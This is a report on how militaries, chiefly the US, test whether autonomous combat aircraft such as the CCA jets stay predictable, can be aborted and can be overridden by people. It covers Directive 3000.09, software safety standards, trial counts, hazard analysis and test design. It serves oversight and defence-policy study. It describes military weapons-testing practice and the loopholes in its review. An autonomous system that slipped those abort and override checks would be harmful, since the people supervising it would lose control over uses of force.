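# How militaries test whether autonomous combat aircraft can be controlled

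## What is being tested, and who does the testing

An autonomous combat aircraft is a military aircraft whose software, rather than a pilot, chooses its manoeuvres and tactics. Drones have followed planned routes by themselves for decades, but the ability to fight a manoeuvring opponent at fighter speed is newer. Before an air force puts such an aircraft into service, it has to be satisfied that the aircraft will do roughly what its operators expect, that someone can stop it, and that a person who sees it doing the wrong thing can choose a different action in time. Air forces have long experience in showing that a wing will hold or an engine will restart, but much less in showing that software meets these three requirements. Most of what they have published on the subject is American.

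The main examples come from two American projects. The X-62A VISTA, the only aircraft of its kind, is a two-seat F-16 fighter modified for research so that test software can fly it, with safety pilots aboard who can disconnect the software and take the controls. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it for dogfights under software control in a programme named Air Combat Evolution. The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme is buying uncrewed jets for service alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 the U.S. Air Force, in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, announced production contracts for two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44 (the prototypes are called YFQ-42 and YFQ-44), and a plan to buy more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. By September the target had grown to at least 500 by 2032, as Trevithick (2026) reported in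 *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. A YFQ-42 has also launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile in an Air Force test, according to Singsit (2026) in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*.

### Flying the jet and fighting with it

Modern fighters relied on software long before any software chose their tactics. The F-16's designers gave up natural stability to gain agility, so the aircraft does not return to steady flight on its own after a disturbance, and a flight control computer has to keep correcting it. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, the Air Force test pilot Gregory Search (2025) repeats a saying that the pilot does not really fly the F-16 but sends a "request" to this system. Flight control software keeps the aircraft stable and carries out requests, while mission autonomy software takes over the pilot's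 job of deciding what to request.

Designers can divide the work between the tactical software and the flight controller in different ways. DARPA's software on the X-62A had the same controls as a pilot (stick, rudder and throttle), so it had to handle the fine detail of each turn. *BVR Sim* (2026), a simulator for training software to fight beyond visual range, leaves that detail to a separate flight controller. At each step the tactical software picks one of 15 changes of heading, one of 15 changes of altitude, one of 9 changes of speed, and whether to fire, which makes 4,050 possible orders. The flight controller then works out how to fly the chosen heading, altitude and speed changes.

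The CCA also separates high-level mission decisions from routine flying. *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes mission autonomy software as letting the jet take complex action on basic directions from a pilot in another aircraft. Separate "flight autonomy" software handles routine jobs such as taking off, holding a flight path and landing. A government standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, sets the boundary between the two so that a vendor can add new tactics without altering the certified flight controls, according to the trade outlet Army Recognition. The Air Force calls this buying "software sold separately". Anduril's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026) reports that one aircraft flew with two vendors' mission software during a single flight.

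Because of this separation, testers do not have to prove again that the jet is stable each time a vendor revises the tactics. But the tactics can now change far faster than the aircraft, and a jet's long, clean record with one vendor's software does not show how it fights with another's.

### Where the tactics come from

The oldest method is to write the tactics down as rules. According to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024), developers usually gather what experienced pilots know, turn it into a conceptual model, and program that model as a script of rules. A rule might make the aircraft swerve if an enemy is close and in pursuit. Developers often arrange the rules as a behaviour tree, a branching diagram that the program runs through repeatedly, trying one action and falling back on the next if the first fails. The work is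 slow, and some of the pilots' knowledge is lost in the process. Gorton and colleagues, who are interested in training pilots, also complain that today's simulated opponents are too predictable. A tester would see that as an advantage, because if a scripted aircraft makes a strange turn, someone can find the rule that produced it.

Software can also plan by search. It uses a model of how the aircraft move to simulate many possible sequences of moves, then picks the one with the best outcome. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind strong Go-playing programs, builds a tree of possible moves from simulated play. Even when the search program's code is easy to read, no one can predict its choice of move from the code alone, because the choice depends on the situation and on how accurate the model is.

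In reinforcement learning nobody writes the tactics. The software tries actions, usually in simulation, and collects points and penalties, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that it scores better next time. In the standard notation, training looks for the policy $\pi$ (a rule that turns each situation $s$ into an action $a$) with the highest expected total reward:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

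Here $R$ is the reward for taking an action in a situation, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Designers control the reward, $R$, but its consequences can surprise them. Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, trained simulated F-16s for two-against-two fights. The main part of their reward compares where opposing aircraft are pointing. A blue jet pointing straight at a red jet that is pointing directly away from it scores +1 for that pair, the reverse scores −1, and a head-on meeting scores 0. The program averages the scores over all the pairs. After six to seven hours of training with the best of four algorithms, the blue jets supported each other and coordinated their manoeuvres in ways that Brazilian fighter pilots recognised from their own training, although nobody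 had told the jets to cooperate. In earlier, informal trials, the researchers had rewarded each aircraft for its own advantage, and the jets worked at cross purposes and left the formation uncovered. The researchers learned which tactics each reward produced by running the training and observing the results.

They had little alternative, because training produces a neural network, which is a large set of numbers used to multiply and combine the inputs to produce an action. It contains no line such as "if the enemy is close, swerve". Gorton and colleagues call the rationale for a network's actions "implicit". *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026), which is about controlling airflow, not combat, makes the same point about learned policies in general and adds that high reward alone is weak grounds for trusting one. Researchers can probe a network, for example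 by measuring which inputs affect its choices or by altering an input and seeing what changes. These methods give clues about what a policy relies on, but much less assurance than a programmer gets from reading a rule, so testers rely mostly on running the software in many situations and recording what it does.

Mixed designs ease the problem somewhat. Dantas and colleagues took a hand-written behaviour tree and replaced only the branch that governs the engagement itself with a neural network. They left collision avoidance, reactions to threats and the return to base as they were. They say this keeps the system inspectable, which is fair for the tree as a whole, though the learned branch is as opaque as any other network. They tested the system only in simulation, at constant altitude, against opponents that did not adapt. When the Air Force announced the CCA contracts, it did not disclose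 how much of the jets' tactics the vendors write by hand and how much they train.

### Controllability and its parts

In this report, "controllability" covers three properties, though it is not an official Pentagon term. Predictability is how well testers and operators can say in advance what the aircraft will do in a given situation. Abort authority is the power of a person or an automatic monitor to end an engagement or a flight, together with the equipment that carries this out. Human override means that a supervisor notices unwanted behaviour in time to replace the software's choice with their own.

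An aircraft can have one of these and lack the rest. If a drone flies a fixed route and carries no radio receiver, anyone with the flight plan can work out its position at any minute, but nobody can call it back. Another drone might have a reliable cut-off switch and learned tactics that send it left on one run and right on the next, from almost the same starting point. Its operators can end the flight whenever they like, but they cannot plan around it and will struggle to tell a fault from a clever move.

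Speed causes a different failure. Two fighters closing head-on at a combined 1,000 knots get about 500 metres closer every second. If a supervisor on the ground needs three seconds to see a bad choice, understand it and send a command, the aircraft will by then be a kilometre and a half closer together, and a missile may already have been launched. The switch still works, so testing it alone would not reveal this failure, and each property therefore needs its own test.

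### Who selects the target

Pentagon policy instead classifies weapons by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended, once activated, to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

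Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who selects the target, not on who does the flying. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, prioritise selected ones, time the shot and guide the missile to its target, as long as the operator decides what to attack. The Department of Defense reads "group" narrowly, so a particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as one but a type of aircraft does not. Under this definition, a jet that attacks four aircraft an operator has picked out is semi-autonomous, even if it does all the manoeuvring and firing itself. The same jet would be autonomous if its orders were to attack any fighter of a certain model that it met.

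The Air Force describes the CCA as semi-autonomous. Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode is exempt from the special approval by senior officials that some autonomous weapons need. Even so, a "semi-autonomous" jet may fight with nobody steering it. The directive does not cover unarmed test aircraft at all, even if software chooses their every move. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, complained in July 2026 that people routinely conflate these categories. The definitions may soon change. In June 2026, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, the administration's new name for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December.

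### Two kinds of test, and who decides what

Developmental testers look for faults and check that the aircraft meets its specifications while engineers are still designing the system. They might fly the same intercept twenty times, changing one condition at a time, to learn whether the software always keeps a set distance from other aircraft. In operational testing, military users operate the system under realistic conditions so that testers can judge whether it is effective and suitable. The testers might give the jets to a fighter squadron, add jamming and an opposing force that is free to surprise the squadron, and see whether the squadron does its job any better. Software that passes the twenty intercepts can still be useless or dangerous under these conditions.

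No single body certifies that an aircraft is controllable. The programme office, which runs the purchase for the Air Force, turns the service's needs into contract requirements, sets the schedule and chooses the vendors. For the CCA, it has a pool of six mission software suppliers and plans to pick a primary one by summer 2027. It also has unusual leverage over them, because the Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software proves useful to operators. The office wants a good aircraft but must also meet a deadline and a budget, which is the main reason for having testers outside it.

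Contractors build the software, train it if it uses machine learning, and are the first to fly it. In *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026), General Atomics announced that its YFQ-42A had flown with mission software from Collins Aerospace. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the software controlled the jet for more than four hours while a person on the ground sent it commands, which the company said it carried out "with high accuracy." A contractor may decide how its software works and when to demonstrate it, but cannot accept the software on the government's behalf.

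Government flight testing centres on Edwards Air Force Base in California. The base's own account describes Collins and Shield AI testing their software on the two CCA designs. The Air Force's 412th Test Wing, based at Edwards, plans and flies developmental tests and can refuse or halt a flight it judges unsafe. The Air Force Test Pilot School, also at Edwards, trains the people who do this work and takes part in research flights. Search notes that the X-62A flights drew on the school's resources, dozens of organisations and months of detailed planning. These testers decide whether a particular flight goes ahead and report what happened on it, but it is not their job to judge whether the Air Force should buy the aircraft.

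Each service also has an operational test agency that is separate from its programme offices. The Air Force's agency, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, runs operational tests and reports whether the system is effective and suitable. Its findings can damage a programme's reputation but do not cancel it. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the operational test office, sits above the services. Under the directive, this office oversees the standards for realistic testing, approves the operational test plans of major programmes and any others under its oversight, and independently judges whether the results meet the standard. It can also direct further testing when the software changes after the initial operational test, but the directive does not give it a vote on fielding.

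Unless the Department of Defense exempts an autonomous weapon, three senior officials must approve it before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. In cases of urgent military need, any of these four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review.

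## Turning policy into requirements that can be tested

Directive 3000.09, which officials use to approve autonomous weapons, is overdue for an update. The White House memorandum, which also orders yearly reviews of the directive, set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for the update, but as of 5 December there was no public sign of a new version. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the yearly National Defense Authorization Act, notes that the Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so Congress should know if a new version exists. Until one appears, programmes have to meet the 2023 version.

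The memorandum gives some idea of what the rewrite should contain. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it when needed. This definition covers abort authority and human override. It omits predictability, which the separate definitions of reliability and robustness partly cover.

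### What the directive requires

The central rule of the 2023 text is that a weapon's design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. That rule is hard to test. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, says that the Department of Defense does not define "appropriate" and that the rule does not require manual control. On her reading, a person has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own. The provisions relevant to controllability are narrower, and testers can turn most of them into tests with some work.

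One of the directive's requirements is that a weapon must function as anticipated, in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring predictability. To test it, somebody has to write down before the flight what the aircraft should do. Testers who only watch the flight and then agree that the jet's moves looked reasonable learn something about the jet, but not whether anyone could have predicted those moves. The choice of adversary also matters, because a pilot who has flown against the software for a week and noticed that it always breaks left under pressure makes a harder test than a scripted opponent.

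The weapon must also complete each engagement within limits, including time and area, that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

The interface must show the weapon's supervisors the system's status, distinguish their actions from the system's, and give them clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. The Pentagon's AI principles, which the directive incorporates, add that its personnel must be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. None of these requirements sets a time limit, so even a clear procedure could take too long to use in a dogfight.

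Testing has to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that arises when parts of a system, or several aircraft, interact. A benign example is the simulated jets in the work by Dantas and colleagues, which learned to cover each other without being instructed to. The directive doesn't prescribe a method for this analysis. Testers can't write test cases for behaviour nobody has thought of, but they can vary the conditions widely, look for runs that differ from the rest, and find out why.

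Testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the software on new data, and show before fielding that they can do so quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive does not specify how quickly. Engineers may be able to fix a scripted aircraft by editing one rule, but a learned policy may need more training, which can change the aircraft's behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault. Testers then have to check whether their earlier results still apply, and faster retraining makes these checks more frequent.

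The retesting provisions address this only in part. After the initial operational test, changes must be tested further to show that they have not degraded critical safety features, with automated tools wherever feasible. The directive describes a system by its "operating states" and a "state transition matrix", roughly a table of which states can lead to which. A new or revised state calls for extra tests, and a change to the matrix may call for an operational retest of the whole system. That suits an aircraft with named modes such as patrol, intercept and return. But a retrained network could keep the same modes and transitions while flying quite differently within each mode. The retrained network would still have to be tested, but without a change to the matrix, the provision for a whole-system retest might not apply.

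The directive divides the work of turning this policy into specifications oddly. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements for all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For the AI elements, that official works with the Pentagon's chief AI officer on testable requirements for implementing the AI ethical principles, which are quite different from requirements for how a jet manoeuvres. The under secretary also oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive doesn't specify any.

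Its definition of failure does limit what those figures could be. Failure covers any loss of intended function or inability to perform as designed, whatever the cause, including coding errors, jamming, decoys, confusing displays and unforeseen battlefield situations. Programmes must "minimize" failures. The Department of Defense uses that word to mean reducing the risk of unintended engagements (uses of force against people or objects that nobody meant to attack) to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. It does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets", so a jet that never fires would not meet the requirement.

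### The senior review and the ways around it

Before formal development, the reviewing officials check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps engagements within limits and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. They also check that there is a plan for realistic testing. By the second review, before fielding, the programme must have demonstrated that operators can exercise judgment with the real controls and training. It must also have a monitoring scheme that can detect changes in the environment, the data or the weapon's use that might cause failures. Both reviews require a legal opinion.

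In smaller programmes, contractors can build and fly early prototypes before any senior official has approved anything, because formal development begins only after the preliminary design review. "Fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

Besides purely semi-autonomous weapons, the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles by intercepting sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people). It also exempts non-lethal weapons that use no physical force against materiel, such as electronic jammers. The exemption closest to air combat covers operator-supervised weapons that select materiel targets to defend deployed drones, and it is not limited to sudden or massed attacks. An uncrewed jet that chose its own targets to protect another uncrewed jet might qualify if a person was supervising. Much would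 depend on whether a crewed enemy fighter counts as "materiel", and the directive refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary for that definition.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers it. The people running the programme must judge whether new tactics software changes the weapon that much, although a working group of Pentagon officials will advise them if asked.

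The urgent-need waiver removes the senior review but not the testing. The test provisions are in a separate part of the directive and apply to all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including exempt ones, however the Pentagon buys them. But officials outside the programme do not have to confirm that a waived or exempt weapon was tested and that the tests showed what they should. A congressional watchdog's report of October 2026 suggests that this check has some value. According to Eisner's summary of it in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow its own AI guidelines.

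### How much scrutiny the software gets

For system safety, the directive refers programmes to Military Standard 882E, a 2012 document that the Pentagon amended in 2023. Engineers normally rate a hazard by multiplying its severity by its likelihood. For software, the standard replaces likelihood with a measure of control, on the grounds that the probability of a software failure is very hard to estimate and that past data on other programs are little help. This measure reflects how much the software commands and whether anyone or anything can step in before an accident. Combining it with the severity of the accident gives an index from 1 (most scrutiny) to 5 (none).

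| What the software does | Index if the accident is catastrophic | Index if it is critical |
|---|---|---|
| Controls hazardous equipment, with no chance for anyone to detect a fault and step in | 1 | 1 |
| Controls hazardous equipment, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act | 1 | 2 |
| Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with independent backups | 2 | 3 |
| Informs an operator, who need not act on it to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 |
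| Has no bearing on safety | 5 | 5 |

"Catastrophic" includes any death, or a loss of at least $10 million, so most serious faults in a combat jet qualify. At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 it no longer has to analyse the code, and at index 3 it doesn't have to analyse the design either. At index 4 it only has to run safety tests. A programme can skip some of this work, but at index 1 it must then record the remaining risk as high and get a senior official to accept it.

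The standard calls software in the top row "autonomous" and software in the row below "semi-autonomous", but Directive 3000.09 uses both words differently. If an operator picks the target and the jet then manoeuvres too fast for anyone to intervene, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the directive, while its manoeuvring software may be autonomous under the standard.

When the possible accident is catastrophic, adding an independent monitor moves the software down a row but leaves it at index 1. The index falls only if the design has independent backups and a person or another system has to complete the command, as when a pilot must confirm each weapon release.

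The scheme is poorly suited to learned tactics. Index 1 differs from the other levels in requiring engineers to read the code, but reading a neural network's code tells them little about its tactics. A programme could meet every requirement at index 1 and still know less about the jet's behaviour than it would about a scripted aircraft's at index 2. The standard also grades the engineers' work rather than producing a failure rate for the software, so a programme that wants a number it can confirm or refute by testing has to set one itself.

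### One requirement, worked through

Take the clause on ending engagements. Suppose a commander authorises an uncrewed jet to attack two enemy drones that an operator has picked out, inside a block of airspace 60 km by 40 km, within the next ten minutes. A programme might write the following, in which every number is invented for illustration:

> If the jet can no longer complete the attack inside the authorised area and time, it shall, within 2 seconds, either break off or ask the operator and hold fire until the operator answers. Tests shall show, with 95% confidence, that it fails to do so in fewer than 1 in 100 such cases.

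The boundary is hard to draw, partly because it applies to missiles as well as the jet. If a missile takes 40 seconds to reach its target, the jet must fire it at least 40 seconds before time runs out, and the missile must stay inside the block. The directive also does not define "engagement" or "terminate", so the programme has to decide whether terminating an engagement means only turning away with the missiles still aboard, or also steering a missile in flight off its target.

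The test range should use its own tracking of the aircraft to start the two-second clock. If testers relied on the jet's estimate of its position, a jet with a wrong estimate could cross the boundary without detecting it and still pass. Testers would also have to include cases in which the operator says nothing. Silence does not count as input, so the jet must continue to hold fire.

The failure rate and the confidence level together set the number of trials. Let $p$ be the true probability that the jet fails in a trial. If trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The programme wants a clean record to be unlikely, no more than 5%, if the true rate is 1% or worse:

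$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

So the jet needs 299 trials without a single failure. Other choices give very different bills:

| Failure rate to rule out | 80% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 16 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 161 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If each flight yields four usable trials, 299 trials take 75 flights, a large but conceivable number. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 749 flights, so most of the evidence for that figure would have to come from simulation.

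A rule that allows no failures can also reject a good aircraft. A jet that fails in one case in 200, half the failure rate the requirement allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The programme could instead allow one failure in 473 trials, which gives the same 95% assurance and raises that jet's chance of passing to about 32%. Raising the chance much further would require more trials, a better jet or a weaker claim.

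These figures hold only for the mix of conditions in the trials. Three hundred runs in clear weather with a good radio link provide almost no evidence about how the jet handles jamming, and running the same deterministic simulation 299 times amounts to one trial. No sample size can account for an adaptive adversary, who looks for the conditions in which the jet fails.

The requirement also has a flaw, because a jet that abandoned every attack would score perfectly. Given how the directive defines failure, the programme needs a second requirement, for example that the jet breaks off no more than 5% of the attacks it could have completed within its limits. Meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet, since a more cautious jet will cross fewer boundaries but abandon more attacks it could have completed.

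| Part of the requirement | What the directive fixes | What the programme has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Time, area and other limits must match the commander's and operator's intentions | The limits themselves, and whether a missile's flight counts |
| Response | End the engagement, or get operator input before continuing | What counts as ending it |
| Time limit | Nothing | 2 seconds |
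| Failure rate | "Acceptable levels" | 1 in 100 |
| Confidence | "Sufficient" | 95% |
| Needless break-offs | The weapon must still meet mission objectives | 5% |
| Test conditions | Realistic, with adaptive adversaries | Which conditions, and in what proportions |

Policy thus sets the kind of behaviour the jet must show, and the programme sets nearly every number. A fair reason for this is that an armed jet near an airliner route should be held to a lower failure rate than a decoy drone over open sea. The directive calls for testing to match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. But the programme office that proposes the numbers also has a schedule to meet, and an outsider who reads only that the jet "met its requirement" cannot tell whether the allowed failure rate was 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

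British rules don't set the numbers either. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), covers AI across defence, whereas Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. It makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations and requires higher-level approval for riskier uses. British military safety practice also relies on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. An American programme can satisfy Standard 882E largely by completing the tasks that go with its index. A British programme has to explain why its evidence supports its conclusion, so someone must defend a figure like 1 in 100, though the figure may still be a poor one.

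### The dispute over the standard

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons functioned as anticipated. Since 2023, the directive has required them only to provide "sufficient confidence" of this. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, pointed out the change when the new wording came out.

The new wording describes testing more accurately. No finite number of trials can ensure anything, as the arithmetic above shows, so a tester could not truthfully sign a statement that used the word "ensure". But "sufficient" needs a number, and the directive specifies who sets it without giving the number itself. The Pentagon played down the revision at the time. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled it, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

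Critics have focused on ways the directive's requirements could be avoided. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, objected to loopholes in the 2023 text, including the waiver. The 2012 waiver clause did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 clause drops that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews. The advocacy group ARI, in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), complained to the armed services committees that "levels of human judgment" is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress, as the pending rewrite illustrates.

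The argument for going faster is that delay has its own risks. An air force that takes three more years to test its drones may have to send pilots instead, or face an opponent that did not wait. In its memorandum, the White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 AI strategy memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In line with this urgency, the Pentagon wants a new four-star command for uncrewed forces in initial operation by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

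Delay has drawbacks that a good rule should take into account, and the directive already does so. It allows a waiver for urgent need, and its definition of failure does not require the lowest possible risk. To show that the review is the bottleneck, its opponents would need to identify useful weapons it has held up, and the White House memorandum names none. Hegseth's comparison of risks also assumes that someone has measured how badly a system might behave. The Pentagon would measure that through testing, but the operational test office, which oversees much of that work, faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

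The laws Congress has passed so far concern reporting. Besides the briefings on changes to the directive, Basumallik and colleagues describe a fiscal 2025 law that requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A fiscal 2026 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver and to give its reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to report when a waiver outlasts its expected term. These laws help Congress see who skipped the review, but they do not specify how reliable a programme's abort function has to be.

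The drafts for fiscal 2027 go further. The Senate committee's version would write the senior review into law, along with criteria for testing. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would need human supervision, a means of intervention or termination, a fail-safe way to take manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. A repository would also record failures and near misses, which could in time give programmes some evidence for their failure rates. The Senate text does not directly address the waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive.

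The House committee would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* adds that the House version would extend the directive to mission planning. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a similar expansion, on the grounds that the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets is now as much the weapon as the drone is. Such a change would expand what has to be tested. A jet could pass every trial of its abort function and still attack the wrong aircraft because planning software on the ground had listed that aircraft as a target. In late October 2026, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to add safeguards to the bill.

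## Testing predictability in simulation

Showing that software rarely fails can take hundreds or thousands of trials. Few programmes could fly that many, so testers run most of them in simulators before the software controls a real aircraft. A simulated crash harms nobody, and computers can run many fights at once, often faster than real time. Live flights are slow and expensive to arrange. Search puts the cost of flight time for DARPA's X-62A trials in the millions of dollars, and says that teams had to complete software-only simulation, then simulation with real hardware connected, before they could fly.

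The main public guide to this work is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which is advisory, not binding. It estimates that an autonomous system could face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action. Just 30 yes/no conditions give more than a billion combinations, and 40 give more than a trillion. Engineers can test a wing under a few loads and use physics to work out how it will behave under the loads in between, but they may have no comparable way to predict what a neural network will do between tested cases. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that AI models can be sensitive to small changes in input, which makes it hard to generalise from tested cases to untested ones.

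Simulations that cover many cases are simplified, while the most accurate tests are too expensive to repeat often. The Department of Defense therefore recommends alternating between the two. Testers first run very large batches of simplified simulations on single components, such as target detection. They set aside the conditions in which the software clearly succeeds or fails, and run detailed tests on the rest. If a detailed test contradicts the batch results, they look for the flaw in the simplified model, fix it and run the batch again. Then they add more components and repeat the process. But if the simplified model is wrong about a condition that looked safe, no detailed test will expose the error, so a careful team would also run some detailed tests on conditions picked at random.

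### Looking for hazards on paper

One of the guidebook's methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), does not involve running the software at all. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as a death or a destroyed aircraft, and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback comes back. For every command in the diagram, they consider four ways it could cause harm:

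- The controller fails to give the command when it is needed.
- The controller gives it when it creates a hazard.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or goes on too long.

Finally, they work out how each unsafe command could arise. For example, they might ask what happens if a safety pilot commands the software to disconnect halfway through a hard turn close to the ground. Testers can turn the resulting list of unsafe commands and the circumstances behind them into test cases and design changes.

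The guidebook describes a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, in which a team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. For example, some handovers between the human and the software were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make a handover safe was not necessarily safe. The case study is a good argument for doing the analysis before flight, although it does not show how many of these issues another careful review would have caught.

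STPA does not estimate how likely a hazard is, and its results depend heavily on the analysts' skill. Testers can use it to find that a late disconnection is dangerous, but they still have to run the system to learn how often one happens.

### Six runs for ten conditions

Testers who cannot run every combination of conditions can choose a small set that covers every pair, because many software faults appear when just two conditions coincide. If ten conditions might affect a jet, and each is either present or absent, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. Six well-chosen runs are enough to include, for any two conditions, at least one run with both, one with neither, one with only the first and one with only the second.

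The table leaves every condition out of run 1 and includes each one in a different set of three of the other five runs. There are $\binom{5}{3} = 10$ ways to choose three runs from five, one for each of the ten conditions.

| Condition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio jamming | – | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| GPS lost | – | yes | yes | – | yes | – |
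| Thick cloud | – | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
| Night | – | yes | – | yes | yes | – |
| Low fuel | – | yes | – | yes | – | yes |
| Second enemy | – | yes | – | – | yes | yes |
| Friendly jet nearby | – | – | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Decoys | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
| Radar fault | – | – | yes | – | yes | yes |
| Low altitude | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes |

The table works because its runs include all four combinations of any two conditions. Both conditions are absent in run 1. Each is present in three of the other five runs, so at least one run must include both. Their sets of three runs also differ, so each condition appears in some run without the other. Mathematicians call such a table a covering array, and the number of runs it needs grows slowly as conditions are added. With 40 conditions, nine runs are enough to cover every pair.

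None of the six runs combines jamming, lost GPS and low altitude, so a fault that needs all three would go unnoticed. Covering every group of three conditions takes 12 runs. If the jet fails in run 2, testers need more runs to find out which of the six conditions in that run contributed. Six successes also provide almost no evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 100.

The table's most serious limit is that it covers only conditions someone listed. If nobody thought of a low sun, or of an opponent that brakes suddenly to make the jet overshoot, that condition stays at the simulator's default in all six runs. The testers could truthfully report that they tested every pair of listed conditions without having tried the missing one.

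### Searching for failures

Testers can let a program choose each new run from the results so far, instead of fixing all the runs in advance. For boundary testing, they supply a simulation, a range for each input and a measure of performance, such as how close the jet comes to another aircraft. The program searches for places where a small change in the inputs changes the result sharply. For example, the jet might keep a safe distance when another aircraft crosses its path at 0 degrees but not at 100. If the program tests the midpoint each time and keeps the half of the range that contains the change, ten runs can locate it to within about a tenth of a degree, which shows testers where to concentrate their flights.

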